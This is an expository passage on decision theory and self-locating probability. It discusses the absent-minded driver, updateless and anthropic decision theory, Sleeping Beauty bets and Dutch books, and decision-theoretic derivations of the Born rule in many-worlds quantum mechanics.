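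The repair works for this driver, but it needs the thirder's credence. With the halfer's credence of 2/3, continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3. The repair also gives no answer if he cannot randomise. He should exit here if he expects to continue at the other intersection, and continue here if he expects to exit there. So neither "always exit" nor "always continue" is stable, though "always continue" is clearly better. In other games, several policies can pass the test though only one is best, as happened with the men who tossed coins over the vaccines.

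In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that holding the driver's other choice fixed is the only correct approach. Aumann and colleagues had said that a driver could control his action at the other intersection only by wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it would be just as mysterious for him to believe that changing his action now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. This seems right, since he can hardly regard his other choice as unrelated to this one, even though he may be unable to cause it.

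A second example shows how policies can explain a change in probability that looks like an inconsistency. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger with the same kind of memory, in a car that is equally likely to exit or continue at each intersection. A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. At the start, he gives this a probability of 1/4 and should refuse the ticket. At an intersection, his probability is 1/3, so he should buy one. These choices are consistent because they belong to different policies. Buying one ticket at the start loses $5 on average, while buying one at every intersection gains $5, because he always holds two tickets when they win. We can calculate both figures from the probabilities of the trips alone.

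### Updateless decision theory

The driver could avoid all this by working out the best policy while he is still in the bar and then following it. If he forgets the policy, he could work it out again at each intersection. In a 2009 LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asked why Aumann and colleagues had not proposed this. One of Dai's guesses was that this solution ignores the probability of being at the first intersection, which intuitively ought to matter.

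Dai's updateless decision theory ignores that probability on purpose. Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm knows its own source code S. It receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output string Y. It proceeds as follows:

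1. It describes possible worlds as programs that run S wherever the agent acts.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X.
3. It calculates the expected utility of the resulting histories.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The algorithm doesn't revise its probabilities for worlds when it receives the input X. The input matters only because it determines which runs of S the algorithm is now choosing an output for.

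The driver's world is a short program. It runs S once, and if the output is "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise it runs S again, and the payoff is 4 for "exit" and 1 for "continue". Each run receives its own random number. S calculates that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for one third of the random numbers, which is the policy q = 2/3. The driver doesn't ask which of the two runs he is, an idea that *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up as "You're all your copies at once."

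The first version of the theory chose an output for one input at a time. This is a problem for the two men in numbered rooms who win $100 if they press different numbers. They receive different inputs, and the best output for Room 1 depends on what the algorithm does in Room 2, and the other way round. Dai's later version chooses all the outputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a score for every mapping f from inputs to outputs:

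EU(f) = the sum of M(f, E) × U(E), over all possible histories E.

M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements the mapping f. The algorithm finds the best mapping before it reads its input, then applies that mapping to the input.

If the men can only press "1" or "2", there are four mappings. The algorithm is indifferent between the two that win, "press your own number" and "press the other man's number". A single agent choosing between two lotteries can break a tie either way without loss, but the men lose if one follows the first of these mappings and the other follows the second. Two runs of the same program will break the tie in the same way, but two different programs with the same preferences might not.

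### Anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong reached a similar theory by asking what Sleeping Beauty should do instead of what she should believe. "Anthropic" here means that the reasoning involves one's own existence or location. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starts from three principles:

1. An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless she will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences.
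2. If two problems involve identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about.
3. If two situations allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination gives each agent the same utility, the agents should decide the same way in both.

Suppose Al, before going to sleep, cares equally about both men's evenings and adds up their values. Two dinners are worth 1.2 and two envelopes are worth 1, so by the first principle he can commit both men to dinner. Now suppose there was no Al the night before, and the researchers created two identical men with these concerns. Nobody could have made a commitment for them, but by the second principle they should still choose dinner. Armstrong needs the third principle only for agents who care about themselves but not their copies.

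This covers agents who are exactly alike. To include agents who differ, Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal. If both believe that they will decide alike, each stays silent and the belief is true, so this linking is self-confirming. The opposite linking is not self-confirming, because two prisoners who believe that they will decide differently each betray the other, expecting silence in return, and so decide alike.

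An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to the possible worlds. Al and his duplicate could accept that they will press the same button, and would then stop tossing coins to decide about the vaccines.

Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal decision theory. When the agents differ, they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation, so the theory needs a separate rule for that. Its recommendations also depend on how the copies value one another. For example, the price Beauty will pay for a bet depends on whether she adds up her copies' winnings or averages them.

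### Whether location beliefs can reproduce the best policy

Armstrong observes that thirders who use causal decision theory generally make the same decisions as halfers who use evidential decision theory. The driver fits this pattern. The thirder accepts q = 2/3 if he holds his choice at the other intersection fixed, and the halfer accepts it if he changes both choices together. So perhaps someone who wants to keep location weights can always find weights that support the best policy.

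In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) test how far this extends, starting with Newcomb's problem. An agent sees $1,000 in a transparent box, next to an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since her choice can't change what is already inside. But before the prediction, she would have preferred to have a policy of taking only the opaque box.

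Suppose the predictor works by simulating her, and she gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real agent. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so causal decision theory now recommends the best policy.

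The method also works for some less accurate predictors. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, the expected value in advance is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, simulates her on tails and fills the box at random on heads. A thirder then has credence 1/3 in being the simulation, which is more than enough for her to take one box.

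Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth enough, they can assign location beliefs under which causal decision theory allows the best policy. If it jumps, then in some cases no reasonable theory of location beliefs achieves this. Even when the method works, the agent may have to give some probability to being a simulation that nobody has run. The weights then look more like a device for reproducing a good policy than like beliefs about where she is.

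### Independence over policies and over acts

In 2026, an essay on LessWrong urged readers to abandon the independence axiom, and they returned to Dai's complaint about it. Dai replied that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without independence, and that the first write-up came two months after the 2009 argument about location. Another commenter doubted that the theory violates independence. An agent that follows a good policy might seem to violate the axiom in its local choices, but it still has a numerical utility function over policies.

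The two remarks are compatible because they concern different rankings. Suppose the driver ranks policies, and mixes them by tossing a coin in the bar. He prefers q = 2/3, worth 4/3, to always continuing, worth 1. If he mixes each half-and-half with always exiting, worth 0, the mixtures are worth 2/3 and 1/2, so his preference keeps the same order. Independence holds here, and p is an ordinary chance.

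Suppose he tries to rank "exit" and "continue" as acts at an intersection. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but an even chance of each, drawn afresh at each intersection, is worth 1.25. The mixture beats both acts, as the split button beat both vaccines, so no utilities for the two acts can produce this ranking. An updateless agent's ranking of policies can therefore obey independence even when the agent has no ranking of local acts that does.

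However, one of the main arguments for independence does not apply to an agent who chooses policies. If the agent with Allais's preferences chooses a policy at the start and keeps to it, she will not pay a second cent to move the switch back, so she avoids the pointless loss. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if an agent carries out her plans and, at each point, considers only what can still happen. An agent who keeps to a policy because of outcomes that are no longer possible rejects the second condition.

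She could therefore violate independence even over whole policies without falling into this trap. The mother who would rather toss a coin for her car than give it to either child has a preference of this kind, if we describe the outcomes only by who gets the car. Ranking policies instead of acts doesn't by itself mean we should rank them by expected utility. Dai's first write-up used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and as far as Dai knew in 2026, the question of how to handle it was still open.

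### Acts that look worse afterwards

Choosing a policy is most attractive when the agent learns nothing that could distinguish one situation from another, and harder to accept when she learns something that does. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so updateless decision theory recommends it. But when the agent has to pay, she already knows that the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing for her $100.

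This case does not violate independence over worlds. The axiom compares mixtures that share a part, but here her choice after tails also determines what she would have received after heads. Many people find it unacceptable that she should still care about heads.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a similar objection to a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that is closely related to Dai's. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see that taking both guarantees her $1,000 more than taking one. People disposed to take one box mostly end up richer, but Schwarz denies that this makes taking one box rational for someone who can see the money.

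In one reply, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats these acts as cooperation with one's past self. This makes paying the $100 less strange, since people often keep promises that have turned out to be against their interests. But it also concedes much to Schwarz, because caring about cooperating with a past self is an additional value, and someone who lacks it isn't mistaken about which act pays best.

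The objection has much less force against the driver's policy of 2/3, because he never finds out which intersection he is at and so never knows that following the policy is worse. An agent could use policies for situations she can't tell apart and still revise her probabilities for worlds in the usual way. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, but they called commitment to the best policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

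### The weights that remain

The policy view still needs a probability for each possible world. This is easy to miss in the driver's case, because the only chances there are the ones he chooses. The mountaineer has to decide how likely a storm is. If she is fully updateless, she must use the probabilities she had before she saw any evidence and can never replace them. Her policy can be to stay in the hut when the air pressure falls, but how good that policy is depends on her original probabilities for worlds in which falling pressure brings storms. She can't take those probabilities from weather records, since the records are evidence too.

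Her choices would not reveal them either, because her choices depend only on products of probability and utility, as Mr Smith's bets did. If an agent never updates, it is especially hard to say whether the weight she gives a world measures how likely she thinks it is or how much she cares about it.

The location weights may also return in the utility function. To score a world with two men in it, Al has to decide how much each man's evening counts. Armstrong links this choice to the halfer's "reference class", the observers among whom Beauty spreads her credence, which he compares to the group of people she cares about.

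Rudolf Lingens has more reason to object. Suppose that he and the amnesiac at Harvard are in identical states of mind and will make the same choice. If we count the men equally, going down and going up score the same, since each frees one man. But Lingens is 70% confident that he is at Stanford, and he wants to get out himself, so he would say that he is not indifferent.

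## Whether betting can reveal location probabilities

Lingens says he is 70% confident that he is at Stanford, but perhaps he cares more about what happens to the man there. We can test a similar claim about rain by finding the chance of winning at which someone ranks a bet on a roulette wheel equal to a bet on rain. If location weights are ordinary credences, the same test should work on them. But someone who scores whole policies has no reason to expect this, because the value of a policy doesn't depend on location weights.

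The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Her credence in heads depends on how much weight she gives the two wakings after tails, so a bet on the coin is indirectly a bet on which waking she is in.

### The price of a ticket

Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a ticket that costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The stakes are small, so we can assume that every dollar is worth the same to her. Suppose she decides on Sunday to buy at every waking. After heads she buys one ticket and gains 1 − x. After tails she buys two worthless tickets and loses 2x. The plan is worth

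½(1 − x) − ½(2x) = ½ − 1.5x,

so it breaks even at x = 1/3.

Now suppose that after tails the seller refunds one of the two purchases, picked at random. The plan is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, which breaks even at x = 1/2. The coin and the wakings are the same as before, so the break-even price must depend on how many sales count as well as on how likely heads is.

Halfers can use this to explain away the 1/3. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* compares the wakings to a game that pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. In the long run a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that the coin lands heads a third of the time. The article also discusses Berry Groisman's example, in which an experimenter drops one green ball into a box after heads and two red balls after tails. After many tosses, half of the drops were green, but only a third of the balls in the box are. Groisman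 thinks Beauty's question is more like asking about a ball drawn from the box, while the article treats it as more like asking about a drop. The ticket's price can't settle this, because it depends on whether the seller pays out per drop or per ball.

### Four agents, three prices

Beauty names her price x after she wakes up, when her credence in heads may have changed. Her price also depends on whether she counts the purchase she would make at the other waking. A causal decision theorist counts only the current purchase, while an evidential decision theorist assumes that she buys on both days if the coin landed tails, and so loses 2x. With a credence of 1/3 in heads, for example, the evidential decision theorist breaks even when ⅓(1 − x) = ⅔(2x), which gives x = 1/5.

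| Credence in heads | Purchases she counts | Highest price if every purchase stands | Highest price if only one stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | this one | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | this one | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | this one and the linked one | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | this one and the linked one | 1/5 | 1/3 |

If Beauty pays up to 1/3 when every purchase stands, she could be a thirder who counts one purchase or a halfer who counts two. Changing the terms of sale doesn't distinguish them, because both then move to 1/2. An agent who picks the best policy on Sunday also pays 1/3 under the first terms and 1/2 under the second, and she needs no credence about her location. The same point of indifference therefore fits several combinations of credence and decision rule. A bet on rain doesn't have this problem, because no other purchase is linked to it.

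*Sleeping Kelly* objects that arguments of this kind confuse dollars with VNM utilities. It considers a bettor who stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes, and who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many runs. On Sunday, she would choose b to maximise ½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b). On waking, if she is a thirder, she would maximise ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b). The second formula is two-thirds of the first, so both give b = 1/3.

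This is a better treatment of money, but it has the same ambiguity. The first formula uses a probability of one half and counts two bets, while the second uses one third and counts one. The article also shows that a halfer who bets for growth can be led into a guaranteed loss and a thirder can't. But the halfer in that argument judges each bet separately, so the result doesn't apply to a halfer who counts both.

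### Bets that lose for certain

If some rows of the table describe irrational agents, we could rule those out and perhaps infer credences from the remaining rows. Briggs (2009) tried this with Dutch books in "Putting a Value on Beauty", a chapter of *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*.

The seller in a Dutch book must not rely on information that Beauty lacks. Joseph Halpern proposed a book against thirders that works only if the seller makes the second offer on Monday and not on Tuesday. If Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to one half and she turns the bet down. To keep the seller from knowing more than Beauty, Christopher Hitchcock suggested putting him to sleep and waking him along with her, with the same loss of memory. He then has to make the same offer at every waking.

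Hitchcock's own book is against halfers, and Briggs added one against thirders. The figures are Beauty's gains in dollars:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's bet on Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each waking | +10 | −10, twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs's bet on Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs's bet at each waking | −20 | +5, twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer thinks both of Hitchcock's bets are fair, so she will accept them if the seller adds a cent or two. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 from it. Briggs's bets guarantee a loss for the evidential thirder, who expects ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0 from the waking bet and will also accept it for a small bonus. Both sets of bets use the prices in the earlier table. Hitchcock's waking bet amounts to buying a $20 heads ticket for $10, half its prize. Briggs's amounts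 to selling a $25 heads ticket for $5, a fifth of its prize.

Briggs also proved that the causal thirder and the evidential halfer are safe from such books. Let P(w) be the probability of world w before we consider location, n(w) the number of wakings in it, and X(w) what the bet pays at each waking. Both agents accept a bet exactly when

the sum of P(w) × n(w) × X(w), over all worlds w, is above 0.

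The thirder's credence includes the factor n(w), and the evidential reasoner's payoff includes the same factor, so the evidential thirder applies it twice and the causal halfer never applies it. Briggs compares the two safe agents, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer, with an imaginary person who bets only once in each world, for stakes scaled up by the expected number of wakings. That person has ordinary credences, and nobody can construct a Dutch book against her if those credences are consistent and she revises them in the usual way.

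Briggs therefore advises causal decision theorists to be thirders and evidential decision theorists to be halfers. Measuring accuracy leads to the same pairing, because Briggs thinks that a causal reasoner should add up her errors across wakings and an evidential reasoner should average them. Someone who hasn't chosen a decision theory can't use these bets to decide what to believe.

The evidential halfer's safety from Dutch books also has a limit. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a case in which Beauty wakes on both days, in coloured rooms. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Halfers and thirders agree that if Beauty finds herself in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and that the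 second coin landed on "opposite" in two of them.

On Sunday she can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". In every white or black room she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if the coin landed on "opposite". If she buys whenever she can, she loses $2 however the coin lands. A causal reasoner in the white room values the second ticket at ⅔ × $33 = $22, so she refuses to pay $24. An evidential reasoner assumes that she would also buy in a black room, so she expects to gain ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4 and accepts.

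Conitzer explains that, from a causal thirder's point of view, the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that usually cancel out. She gives too little probability to worlds with many wakings, and then counts what happens in them too many times. The mistakes cancel only if the linked wakings are exactly alike, and here they aren't, because Beauty can tell white from black. The two agents who paid the same for a heads ticket treat these bets differently because they follow different decision rules. We can't tell from the bets who is a halfer, since everyone has the same credences in this case.

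Thirders who follow causal decision theory can also face a sure loss. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs one in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. It suggests that causal decision theory is at fault, because the theory lets outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible affect her choice. A thirder can accept that explanation and still keep her credence.

Other halfers argue, as in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, that a halfer can accept a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, without being irrational. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* adds that a causal halfer who hears about Hitchcock's bets in advance can refuse to take part in the experiment. Refusing would save her money, but if she has to refuse because she knows she would accept a bad bet, something is wrong with how she bets.

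### A wrong belief that pays better

Conitzer shows that we can go badly wrong if we set Dutch books aside and ask which credence earns the most. In his game with three wakings and no coin, causal reasoning led Beauty to press Right every time for $100, when pressing Left every time would have paid $200. Another version adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads she plays the original game, and after tails she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times either way, so her credence in heads should obviously be 99%.

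A causal reasoner with this credence still presses Right every time and averages $99. If she had the odds backwards and thought tails was 99% likely, she would press Left every time and average $201, but the higher payoff would not make her belief correct.

Conitzer suggests that we might do better with a "myopic" Beauty, who receives her winnings immediately, in chocolate, and cares only about the next few minutes. In an additive game she can ignore the other wakings, whatever her decision theory. If she will trade a third of a bar for a ticket that yields a whole bar on heads, it seems her credence in heads must be 1/3. This removes the problem of linked purchases by stipulating what she cares about, which we can't learn from her bets.

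### Two measures in place of belief and value

Mr Smith's bets showed that choices between acts fix only products of probability and utility. Vladimir Nesov pointed out another way the two can mix, which Wei Dai discussed in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* If a probability function and a utility function represent someone's preferences, two probability functions can too, and we can mix these two until it is unclear which one represents her beliefs.

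Nesov's version ranks events by how good it would be if they were true. Suppose there are two possible states, with probabilities P = (0.5, 0.5) and utilities 3 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 1.5 and 0.5, and dividing these by their total gives a second measure, Q = (0.75, 0.25). The ratio of Q to P is 1.5 for the first state, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the two together. Their expected utilities are 3, 1 and 2, which have the same order, so we can recover the ranking from P and Q alone.

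If we replace P with the average of P and Q, which is (0.625, 0.375), the ratios become 1.2, 0.67 and 1. The order stays the same, but the agent's "belief" in the first state rises from 50% to 62.5%.

With only two states there is little order to preserve, but the method is general. If the ratio for an event was r, it is now 2r/(1 + r), which increases with r, so the order stays the same. The idea also has a precedent in decision theory. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) mention axioms by Bolker that guarantee a representation by the ratio of two measures.

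When an agent with two measures learns something, we update Q by the same rule as P. Weights that stand for concern can therefore respond to evidence as credences do, so Lingens's weights need not be credences just because he would revise them on seeing a sign that reads "Widener". For example, the five copies with labels 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 valued one another's winnings by body mass, so the copy with label 4 at first counts for 4/18 of the total. If a copy learns that she is not the heaviest, the remaining weights add up to 8 and label 4 counts for 4/8, which is the same change a credence would undergo.

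### Belief or concern

If Beauty pays up to 1/3 for a heads ticket, two descriptions therefore fit her behavior. She may assign heads a probability of 1/3 and care only about this waking, or assign it a probability of 1/2 and care about the losses at every waking. Armstrong uses the second description, and Adlam goes further by interpreting the weights in purely self-locating cases as degrees of concern.

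People who believe in real location credences can answer that the argument would also undermine ordinary credences. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* shows that bets on ordinary states like the weather have the same ambiguity, yet nobody concludes that a 30% credence in rain is really a kind of concern for rainy worlds. Dai tentatively offers two reasons for the usual division between probability and utility. It saves work, because we have to update only one of the two functions, and it makes information easier to share, because people with similar priors can pass on a conclusion without all the data behind it.

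But the second reason is much weaker for locations. If the mountaineer tells a friend that rain is 30% likely, the friend can use that probability to plan her own day. Al's probability of one half that he is the original is no use to anyone who can see which room he is in. Dai also set self-locating uncertainty aside in that essay, on the grounds that independence definitely doesn't apply to it.

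A better reply uses someone who reaches the same number without having any copies to care about. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) introduces an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty. Suppose he picks one of the two days at random and looks in. He will find her awake half the time after heads and every time after tails. If she is awake, his credence in heads should be (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3. This is ordinary uncertainty, and he bets only once, so we can't explain his 1/3 by how many wakings he cares about.

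Halfers will say that he learned something, since he might have found her asleep, while Beauty was always going to wake up. But suppose she knows about his visit. Whether or not he is in the room when she wakes, three equally likely combinations of coin and visiting day remain, and only one has heads. By the usual halfer rule she should therefore give heads 1/3 either way, though without a visitor she should give it 1/2. Briggs discusses a similar case with coloured paper and counts this instability against halfers, whatever one thinks about decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* replies to the coloured-paper case that after tails Beauty sees both colours, so the two possibilities overlap and her credence before looking need not be 1/3. She does see both colours over the whole run, but she sees only one at any given waking.

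Other thirders also argue without relying on what Beauty wants. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty gives heads 1/2 while dreaming, then lowers that credence when she learns that someone has woken her today. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, fits the problem into a standard Bayesian framework and explains that thirders are safe from Dutch books because they follow the ordinary principles of rational belief. If arguments like these succeed, Beauty's credence should depend on her evidence, and we don't need her bets to discover what it should be.

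They concern the coin, though, which is a fact about the world. The weights on Monday and Tuesday after tails concern only location, and the two readings are hardest to separate there. Suppose Beauty will certainly wake on both days and gets a bar of chocolate on Tuesday only. Each time she wakes, she can swap whatever that day brings for a piece of chocolate right away. If she is myopic and is indifferent when the piece is two-thirds of a bar, we might infer that she is two-thirds confident that it is Tuesday. But a Beauty who plans for both days, and counts Tuesday's pleasure twice as much as Monday's, would be indifferent at the same size, because never swapping is worth 2 to her and swapping on both days is worth ⅔ + 2 × ⅔ = 2.

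The defender can point out that the myopic Beauty hopes it is Tuesday and will be pleased or disappointed within a few minutes, which is how people normally find out whether a belief was true. Adlam could answer that Beauty gets chocolate at one waking and not at the other, whatever she believed, so the world has not turned out one way rather than another. But Beauty was uncertain only about which day it was, not about what happens in the world.

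## Quantum branching as a test of deriving probability from indifference

We could not separate belief from concern using Beauty's bets, and nothing else about her two wakings gives either waking a weight. Quantum mechanics may offer a better test. On one reading of the theory, every measurement splits the observer into copies who see different results, and the physics assigns each result a number. If we could prove that a rational agent must use those numbers as probabilities, we would have derived a p for coexisting locations without assuming one.

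### Branches and their weights

When physicists measure a particle's spin along some direction, the result is either "up" or "down". Before the measurement, quantum mechanics gives each result an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex. The Born rule says that the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. If the amplitudes are √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) points out that experiments have confirmed such predictions in some cases to 13 decimal places.

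Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel each other out. Suppose a particle can reach a point on a screen through either of two slits, with an amplitude of 0.1 through one and −0.1 through the other. In quantum mechanics, we add the amplitudes before squaring, so the probability of the particle landing there is 0, rather than the 0.02 we would get by squaring each amplitude first. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* uses this effect, called interference, to argue that amplitudes can't simply describe our ignorance of where a particle is.

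In the 1950s the physicist Hugh Everett proposed applying the same equation to detectors and people as to particles. After a measurement, one part of the quantum state then contains a detector showing "up" and an observer who sees "up", and another contains a detector showing "down" and an observer who sees "down". As traces of the result spread into the surroundings, the parts practically stop affecting each other, a process called decoherence. Each part is called a branch, and its weight is its squared amplitude. In this many-worlds reading, both results happen, so it is unclear what a "2/3 probability of up" could be a probability of.

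### From equal branches to unequal ones

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to answer this with decision theory, and described the aim as deriving a "tends to" from a "does". Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed the argument into a rigorous proof, often called the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. Four premises about the agent's preferences carry most of it:

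1. Ordering: her ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
2. State supervenience: her preferences depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
3. Branching indifference: she doesn't care about a split in itself, if it leaves the prizes of her future selves unchanged.
4. Diachronic consistency: if her future selves would all be indifferent to some further step, so is she now, and if some would prefer it and none would mind, she prefers it too.

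Wallace also assumes continuity, and that the agent can prepare branches with any weights and erase the record of a result.

Suppose up and down have equal amplitudes. One act gives the agent a concert ticket on up, and another gives her the ticket on down. After either act, her future selves could erase every record of the spin and keep only their prizes. They wouldn't mind doing this, so by the fourth premise she doesn't mind it now. Once the records are gone, both acts leave the same physical state, with a ticket on one branch, no ticket on the other, and equal amplitudes. She must therefore be indifferent between the acts.

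Now suppose up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3, with the ticket on up. The self who gets the ticket could make another measurement with two equally weighted results and no further prizes, which would divide the up branch into two branches of weight 1/3 each. The agent doesn't mind the extra split, so she ranks the original act equal to one with three equally weighted branches and tickets on two of them. The same method works for other fractions, and further premises extend it to all weights.

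Wallace then builds a utility scale much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, but with branch weights in place of given probabilities. If dinner has utility 0.6 on this scale, a future self with dinner would be indifferent to swapping it for a measurement that yields the concert with weight 0.6. By diachronic consistency, the agent is then indifferent to that swap now. Diachronic consistency takes the place of substitution in this argument, so it is the first premise to examine for anyone who doubts that independence holds for coexisting locations.

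The result is stronger than Savage's in one way. Two people who obey Savage's postulates can disagree about the probability of rain, but all agents who obey Wallace's premises and know the weights must use the same probabilities. Critics have closely examined the gaps in Deutsch's original version. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds a hidden assumption of non-negativity in that version, and argues that this assumption supplies the continuity critics thought was missing.

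### Why not count the branches?

One alternative is to give every branch equal weight because every branch is equally real. Wallace objects that this rule makes the agent care about splits that change nobody's prize. If the agent has a ticket on one of two branches, counting branches gives the ticket a weight of 1/2. If the winner then makes another measurement for no reason and splits that branch in two, two of the three branches have tickets and the weight rises to 2/3.

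This won't persuade someone who does care how many successors she has. A better reply is that there is no definite number of branches to care about. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, explains that decoherence picks out branches only approximately, that we can divide them more or less finely, and that branching is usually continuous. A small change in how we divide the state can enormously alter the number of branches with a ticket while hardly affecting their total weight.

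### Credences in the moment before looking

Wallace's theorem concerns preferences before a measurement, while Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, look for credences. An observer, Alice, who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, since she knows every result will occur. But a typical detector decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so for a moment there are two Alices in the same state, on different branches, and neither knows which she is. They are in much the same position as Al and his duplicate.

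Sebens and Carroll propose the Epistemic Separability Principle, under which Alice's credence about her relation to a detector should not depend on what happens elsewhere. To apply it, they add a second display, which shows a heart if the spin is up and a diamond if it is down. They compare this universe with one where the wiring is reversed, so that the heart appears if the spin is down. Up and down have equal amplitudes in both universes.

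- If we consider only Alice and the spin detector, the two universes are the same. Her credence in down must be the same in both.
- If we consider only Alice and the second display, they are also the same. Her credence in the heart must be the same in both.
- The heart branch is the up branch in the first universe and the down branch in the second.

Her credences in up and down in the first universe therefore both equal her credence in down in the second, so each must be 1/2. With unequal amplitudes the second step would fail, because rewiring the display would change the weight of the heart branch. For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll use a change in the surroundings to split the larger branch in two. A similar argument with three displays then implies that the three resulting branches are equally likely.

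They reject branch counting because it violates their principle. Suppose Alice's particle has been measured but she hasn't looked at the result, and a device then measures Bob's particle only if hers was up. This increases the number of branches from two to three, so branch counting would lower Alice's credence in down from 1/2 to 1/3, though nothing has happened to her, her particle or her detector.

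They don't accept Wallace's complaint that counting branches is inconsistent over time. Someone who counts branches can accept bets that together lose $5 on every branch, but Elga's equal-credence principle has the same problem with ordinary duplicates. Before the duplication, Dr Evil would gladly accept a bet that later pays him $100 and costs the duplicate $300. Afterwards, he would consider a bet fair if it cost Dr Evil $200 and paid the duplicate $200. Together, the two bets leave both men $100 poorer. If we tolerate this inconsistency for duplicates, we can't use it as an objection to counting branches.

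The separability principle has a weak point here too. Sebens and Carroll restrict its general form to changes that create no new copies of the observer elsewhere, but in the quantum case they apply it to a measurement of Bob's particle that produces another Alice. A branch counter will object that creating copies is exactly what changes the probabilities. Sebens and Carroll answer that Alice is asking only about her detector, and concede that the principle is well motivated but not beyond doubt.

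In its favour, a stronger version of the principle also covers ordinary duplicates. This version adds that moving a laboratory shouldn't change anyone's credences, so considering a swap of Dr Evil's base with its replica shows that each man should have a credence of 1/2 that he is Dr Evil. The same principle then explains why we should count people within a branch but not count branches.

### Weights as degrees of concern

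Greaves thinks the agent doesn't need to be uncertain. Before the measurement, Alice should be certain that she will see up and equally certain that she will see down, though no single successor will see both. She needs a way to balance her successors' interests. Suppose that if she signs a form, her up successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. If the chocolate is as good as the olives are bad, she should sign if she cares more about the down successor. On Greaves's account, a branch's weight is how much a rational agent cares about what happens there.

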